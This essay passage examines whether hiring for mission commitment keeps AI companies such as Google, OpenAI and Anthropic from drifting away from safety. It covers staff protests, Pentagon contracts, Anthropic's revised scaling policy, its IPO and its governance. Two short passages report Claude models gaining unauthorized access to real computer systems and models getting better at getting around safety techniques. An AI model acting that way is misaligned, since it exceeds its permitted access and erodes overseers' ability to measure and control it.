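Google had an unofficial motto, "Don't be evil," but it hired engineers mainly for their ability. In 2018 staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war," and about a dozen resigned. Bloomberg reported that a group of engineers had also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive government work.

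That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still work with the military in other areas.

The signers were about 5% of the workforce, and Google had not recruited them to prevent harm. They nevertheless got more of what they asked for than OpenAI's safety staff did in 2024. One reason is that agreeing cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth no more than $15 million at first, and Google's annual revenue was more than $100 billion, although managers hoped for larger contracts later. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, the new purpose was not worth enough to the leaders to justify upsetting the staff. The protest had less effect on the military than on Google, because the Pentagon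 continued Maven with other contractors.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work together to support national security. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law. Some employees objected, but the company did not restore the list.

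Dropping the pledge was a broken commitment rather than mission drift, because Google was not founded to prevent harm. Staff had won the pledge but had no formal power to protect it. By 2025 military work was worth much more to Google, and its staff were in a weaker position. The company had laid off 12,000 people in 2023 and fired about 50 in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. In 2019 it had dismissed four activists for what it called repeated violations of its data-security policies, much the same reason OpenAI gave in 2026. Prosecutors at the federal labor board later accused Google of acting unlawfully in some of the 2019 dismissals.

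### Did researchers change OpenAI's politics?

The best evidence that staff have recently influenced OpenAI concerns its stance on regulation. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman decided against a further $25 million donation to a political group that favors AI, which some researchers had criticized in public. Employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

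An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed internal debate but ultimately based its positions on what it saw in its own technology. Curi's sources also described executives adapting to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they now considered inevitable. Both explanations fit the timing, because the Hugging Face attack alarmed researchers and politicians at the same time. People who described the researchers' influence also had reasons to exaggerate it. Employees like to think they have influence, and one source close to the Trump administration, who complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, wanted a different policy.

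Brockman's donation is the more convincing example, since researchers had objected to that group. But a company gives up less by changing its position on a bill or a donation than by delaying a product. Staff may have influenced OpenAI on questions where it had little to lose by giving way, as Google's staff did with their company in 2018.

In the largest collective statement by AI staff, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared and later reached 1,171, including 394 from OpenAI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) points out that the signatories asked for a way to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

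The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, and both companies officially endorsed the letter, so it isn't evidence that staff pushed reluctant leaders. It is better evidence for the more modest hope in the Cold Takes essay, that staff will accept it if their company's leaders want to hold back. Even that remains untested, because the signers had not yet had to give up a launch or a share sale.

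They also explained that no single workforce could solve the problem because each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If so, even a company whose staff all believed in its mission could conclude that the mission required it to keep going, and a rule that binds its rivals would help it more than another committed recruit.

### Leverage from scarcity

OpenAI's researchers may have influence because they are hard to replace. Curi reports that competition for the best researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their top people.

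Senior AI staff do move between companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that within a month Google lost Noam Shazeer, a leading language-model researcher, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that several key employees left Murati's company, Thinking Machines, and returned to OpenAI in a single week. Lilian Weng, a Thinking Machines co-founder and former head of safety research at OpenAI, also returned to OpenAI, to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

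Scarcity explains why leaders listen to researchers but not what researchers ask for, since those who care only about money will ask for money. Some of OpenAI's researchers used their bargaining power to influence regulation, and people chosen for mission commitment are presumably more likely to do that. But OpenAI's hiring may not be the reason they cared. Employees of Google and Meta, including Meta's chief scientist, also signed the July letter, so concern about AI seems to be common across the profession. A company that hires from such a field can get committed staff without selecting for commitment.

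*TIME* reported that nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts. DeepMind's founders had reportedly secured a promise about military use when they sold the laboratory to Google in 2014. Google kept the contracts, even though DeepMind's researchers were among the most sought-after in the world and would have been hard to replace. A letter signed by a similar share of Google's much larger workforce had succeeded in 2018, when less money was at stake and more of the signers seemed ready to quit.

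The people with the most leverage in a company may not be the ones who care most about safety. A company competing to release the best model suffers at once if it loses the people who train it, but it may still release the next model on time if it loses someone who writes safety reports. Robinson's and Kokotajlo's resignations drew attention to OpenAI, but neither gave it an immediate commercial reason to change. A founder who wants staff to be able to resist drift should therefore look for mission commitment among the engineers who build the product as well as on the safety team.

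That leverage may not last. The signers of the July letter wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems can do more of the work, losing a researcher will matter less to a company, and a threat to resign like the one that brought Altman back in 2023 would be much less effective.

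## Anthropic: screening for mission through rapid growth and a stock listing

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Most of Anthropic's early recruits came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists.

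Zald and Ash expected this kind of split in groups whose members care a great deal about a goal. The split also makes Anthropic the most direct test of mission hiring among AI companies. Its founders had watched one organization change course and set out to hire people who shared their worries. The company then grew very fast, raised enormous sums and, in November 2026, became the first major AI laboratory to sell shares to the public (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The test is imperfect because no comparable company hired the same engineers without asking about their values.

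### The culture interview

Candidates for every job have a culture interview. Daniela Amodei has said the company has held these interviews "since day one." According to Axios' *Scoop*, employees need a nomination to conduct them, and work from suggested questions rather than a script. One applicant said the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

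Two former employees told Axios that the stock question had not always been part of the interview. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. The company apparently added it as its shares became valuable.

The question, which follows the reasoning of the Cold Takes essay, tests whether candidates would go along with a sacrifice their leaders chose, but not whether they would object if the leaders refused to make one. Someone who trusted the Amodeis completely could give an excellent answer and then accept any decision they made. The question about a moral quandary comes closer to testing whether candidates would object, since a good answer might describe standing up to an employer.

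The stock question may also favor candidates who hide their disappointment at losing money over those who admit it. One candidate wrote on Blind that they told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer." Almost anyone would be unhappy to lose that much money, including people who would support the decision. A skilled interviewer can ask a follow-up question to distinguish unhappiness about the loss from opposition to the decision, but it's unclear from one anonymous post how often interviewers do so.

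Candidates have a good financial reason to rehearse. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that the company was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, and that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. The founder of one coaching company said that spending a few thousand dollars could raise someone's salary by $200,000. If so, $4,000 of coaching pays for itself within a year if it improves the chance of getting the job by two percentage points. Much of the coaching presumably covers the technical interviews, but candidates can prepare for the stock question without a coach because the press has published it.

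A source told Axios that Dario Amodei had also questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. He had sounded more confident in February 2026, when he said on a podcast that everyone at Anthropic trusted that their colleagues were there "for the right reason."

### Teaching the mission after people arrive

Anthropic also relies heavily on socialization. Dario Amodei estimated that he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*). Every two weeks he speaks to the staff for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. He also answers employees' questions in writing and tries to avoid the guarded language that companies use in public.

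Staff who hear frankly about the company's problems are better placed to notice drift. But they also learn what the mission requires from the chief executive, who has the most power to change it. If they quickly come to share the chief executive's judgment about when a risk is worth taking, they may have little left to teach the company, as in March's simulation.

Anthropic explains on its careers page that it wants everyone to share its mission because a common purpose lets staff "act swiftly together, rather than being pulled in multiple directions by competing goals." This is a sensible reason to hire people who believe in the mission, and Besley and Ghatak's model predicts much the same benefit. But staff who are protecting a mission sometimes have to slow the company down.

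### From 160 people to more than 5,000

The *New York Times* counted about 160 employees at Anthropic in July 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 2,500 for the first half of 2026. Fore still reported "more than 2,500" in late August, but that figure may have been out of date, because by the end of November Nolan reported more than 5,000.

If these counts are right, at least half of the staff joined after February 2026, and no more than about 3% were there in mid-2023. Growth that fast could considerably reduce the share of staff who are committed to the mission, as in the hypothetical firm described earlier, though nobody has published that share for Anthropic. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

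The interviewers are changing too. According to SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), an employee could start interviewing after 30 days at the company and several stages of training. At a company that doubles in less than a year, recent recruits will soon choose many of the next ones. Schneider's cycle then favors whatever the recent recruits value. The training may counteract this if the people who run it still hold the original values.

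The jobs are also less closely tied to safety. Of more than 500 openings that Fore counted in August, about 90 were in sales, just over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. A salesperson can care as much about catastrophic risk as a researcher does, but has fewer chances to act on that concern at work.

Even if Anthropic screened its staff perfectly, the people it chose for their commitment would do a shrinking share of its work. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that its AI models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further warning that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so the company may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. Culture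 interviews with job candidates can't solve that measurement problem.

### The stock listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they opened on the Nasdaq on November 19 at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). By the close of trading it was worth about $1.76 trillion. Nolan reports that its value fell closer to $1 trillion within ten days.

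Anthropic's contracts may put more pressure on the company than the outside shareholders brought in by its listing do. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, explains that many customers pay for what they use and make no multiyear commitment. Anthropic, however, has committed to buying computing power for years ahead and owes minimum payments even if it does not use the capacity. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

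Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts those computing commitments at $895.4 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

If Anthropic stopped training new models for a year because it thought the next one was too dangerous, it could keep selling its existing models. But customers could switch to a rival's better model, and Anthropic would still have to pay for computing. The company had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could probably afford a short pause. A long one might bring it close to the situation that interviewers ask candidates to imagine.

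### Why people stay

SignalFire reported in July 2025 that Anthropic had a retention rate of 80%, the highest of the AI laboratories, and that 88% of the people offered technical jobs there accepted them. SignalFire is an investment firm that advises start-ups on hiring. It prepared the article with Nick Lewis, who led Anthropic's recruiting for sales and similar jobs and so had an interest in presenting the company's hiring well. SignalFire said that most employees stay because they believe in what they are building, but gave no evidence.

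It also gave no period for the 80% retention figure. If the figure covers one year, Anthropic lost 20% of its staff, compared with an average of about 13% a year at the Stanford start-ups. If it covers two years, Anthropic lost about 11% a year, slightly less than the start-ups.

Even a very high retention rate would not show that Anthropic had kept to its mission, because its shares gave employees a strong reason to stay whatever they believed. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in mid-2026, and the closing price on its first day of trading valued it more than 80% higher. An engineer who quit over a safety decision that summer might have given up a great deal of money, so those who stayed may have been loyal to the mission or just waiting to sell.

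SignalFire's figure is also from 2025, before Anthropic made its most disputed changes, so it can't show how staff reacted to them. It would be more useful to know whether people who joined before 2024 have left faster since February 2026, because it seems to have been long-serving staff who left when the Stanford start-ups changed their terms. Anthropic has not published those figures.

### Refusing the Pentagon

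Anthropic faced two tests of its commitments in February 2026. In one, the Pentagon demanded that the military be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It did accept other military work, and had a defense contract reportedly worth up to $200 million.

President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a "supply-chain risk." Anthropic sued. In August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company has warned investors of "significant reputational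 harm" however the case ends, and that some customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

The refusal may not have cost Anthropic money overall. Axios points out that Anthropic's Claude app rose to first place in the American app stores after the dispute. The contract was worth only about 1% of what the company later earned in one quarter. But its leaders could not have known in February that consumers would reward them, and a government that could ban one product could have done much more. It is fairer to judge the decision by the risk they took than by its outcome, and by that standard it is the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss for its principles.

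The staff's contribution to the decision is unclear. Google's employees forced their leaders to give up a Pentagon contract in 2018, but Anthropic's leaders themselves refused. Committed staff may have made the decision easier, as hoped in the Cold Takes essay, because the leaders had little reason to fear a revolt over lost revenue. They may also have made it harder for the leaders to give in, since some employees would probably have resigned if they had.

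### Limits on Mythos

Anthropic also limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for finding and exploiting security flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the company worked with partners who used the model to find and fix vulnerabilities. A company that cared only about this year's revenue might have sold it widely.

The cost to Anthropic of limiting Mythos to selected partners is also uncertain. The restriction may impress the large companies that Anthropic most wants as customers. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter, so it may not have had the capacity to serve everyone who wanted Mythos anyway.

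Restricting a model's release also does nothing about dangers that arise while the company is testing it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the company took steps to pause some training while it investigated. This is a real but limited example of holding back for safety, since the company was reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

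### The promise to stop

February's other test concerned the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for when more capable models need stronger safeguards. The first version, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set the safeguards each level required. If the models advanced faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up.

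The promise was never absolute. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic could relax its requirements if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. But the general rule was to stop, and the company's leaders would have needed a reason to break it.

The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped the general promise to stop. It lists the safeguards Anthropic will adopt on its own separately from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. TIME reported that the company would consider delaying development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving its safeguards.

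| | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind the models | Stop training more powerful models | Consider a delay if Anthropic is in the lead and the risk is significant |
| Who makes the judgment | Leaders decide whether the safeguards meet a standard set in advance | Leaders decide whether both conditions hold |
| Safeguards that rivals have not adopted | Anthropic adopts them anyway, with an exception added in 2024 | Anthropic adopts some and recommends others for the whole industry |

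Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic attributed the change to competitive pressure and a lack of regulation. A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone, the most careful developer might lose its influence while the others carried on, and the public would be no safer. The new reports may also be more useful to outsiders than a promise nobody could enforce.

But the founders knew in 2023 that they had competitors. A promise to stop matters most when a company has strong reasons to continue, and it offers the public little protection then if competitive pressure is enough to cancel it. Every company's leaders can also make the same argument about their competitors.

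The two decisions of February 2026 fit Besley and Ghatak's model fairly well. Anthropic's leaders kept the limits on how customers used its existing models, which the Pentagon was asking it to give up. Those limits were compatible with growth because the company could still build the next model with them in place. Leaders dropped the promise to stop, which limited the company's ability to build the next model at all, and its whole business depended on that model.

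The staff did not prevent the change, and outsiders don't know how many objected. Under the policy's rules, the board approved changes after consulting the company's trust, and employees had no vote. Many employees may have agreed with their leaders that the most careful company should keep competing.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon rejected that argument. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026 with a public post. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither of his employers was acting responsibly.

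Coxon, who had seen both companies from the inside, said that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed how much was at stake. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. If he is right, Anthropic hired people who cared more about the danger, and that did not stop it from racing. This is one person's impression, and he had just quit, but it is the only direct comparison available.

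Two senior colleagues then publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" about how seriously staff take the risk. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

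Their posts are evidence that mission hiring worked in some respects. The company employed people who understood the danger, and at least two of them publicly said so two months before a share sale. Nolan described both as current employees, and there is no sign that Anthropic punished them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks later, but said it did so because they had broken its rules.

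The posts are much weaker evidence that mission hiring protects the mission. Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept working at Anthropic, as Hirschman thought officials might if they hoped to do more good from inside. Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He was describing AI developers in general, but if this is true of Anthropic, a lack of concern among its leaders can't explain why it keeps building. Whether newer recruits want money would then matter much less, because a company made up entirely of its earliest believers might take the same risks.

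Coxon's resignation was widely reported, and a resignation can draw attention to a problem. But the episode is harder to call a success because it changed nothing. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November, and Coxon spent that day speaking to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction.

### Former allies

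Some people in the safety community have gone further and broken with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organization that sets safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." He said many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely "to get everyone killed." The reasoning is that if the most advanced systems are the most dangerous, a careful company that builds them first may be more dangerous than a careless one that is years behind.

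The critics also say Anthropic was supposed to be a different kind of company. In 2023 it said that it existed largely to do safety research on advanced AI systems, and that it had held its first Claude model back from the public in 2022. Some early supporters understood from Amodei that Anthropic would keep up with the most advanced models without pushing past them. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as ahead of its rivals. Some employees have said that staying behind was a strategy at the time and never a promise.

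An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company set out to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. When Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, left Anthropic's trust, he said he was impressed by how well the commitment to safety had endured as the company grew. As a trustee he had seen more than most outsiders, but he was speaking in a company announcement, where criticism would have been surprising.

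Both sides can point to part of the founding purpose. Anthropic still does a great deal of safety research, restricts some uses of its models and has delayed or limited releases. But its founders thought a rival was not cautious enough, and the company has given up its clearest promise to stop if it could not proceed safely. That is drift on one important point, even though the company announced the change and gave its reasons. The March of Dimes could reasonably leave polio behind because the disease had nearly disappeared, but nobody at Anthropic claims that the risks of AI have nearly disappeared.

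### Who can overrule whom

Besides hiring for mission, the founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside those of shareholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." This wording protects less than it seems to, because it covers building advanced AI as well as being careful with it.

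A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board and can remove the directors it elects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, under arrangements meant to ensure they have no financial interest in the company. Unlike the staff, the trustees have formal power that doesn't depend on anyone threatening to quit.

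When Anthropic went public, the seven founders also received a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to protect them from outside shareholders. This should make it easier for them to make decisions that lower the share price, but it also leaves outside shareholders little power to stop the founders if they drift from the mission.

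Employees received their own class of stock, which has no financial value but lets them vote on a few limited matters. Those votes may turn out to be important. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the first version of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and that it will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

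Mowshowitz also reads the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his account, the company will allow outside evaluators to work inside it, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Investors have therefore heard something different from the candidates whom interviewers ask to imagine the company giving up its ambitions even if its competitors do not.

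If he is right about the votes, employees could decide a dispute between the trust and the founders. For example, if the trustees replaced directors who wanted to release a model the trustees considered too dangerous, the founders would need the employees' support to reverse that decision. OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023 without a formal vote, but Anthropic's staff would have one. About half of them would have joined since February 2026 and learned what the mission means largely from Dario Amodei.
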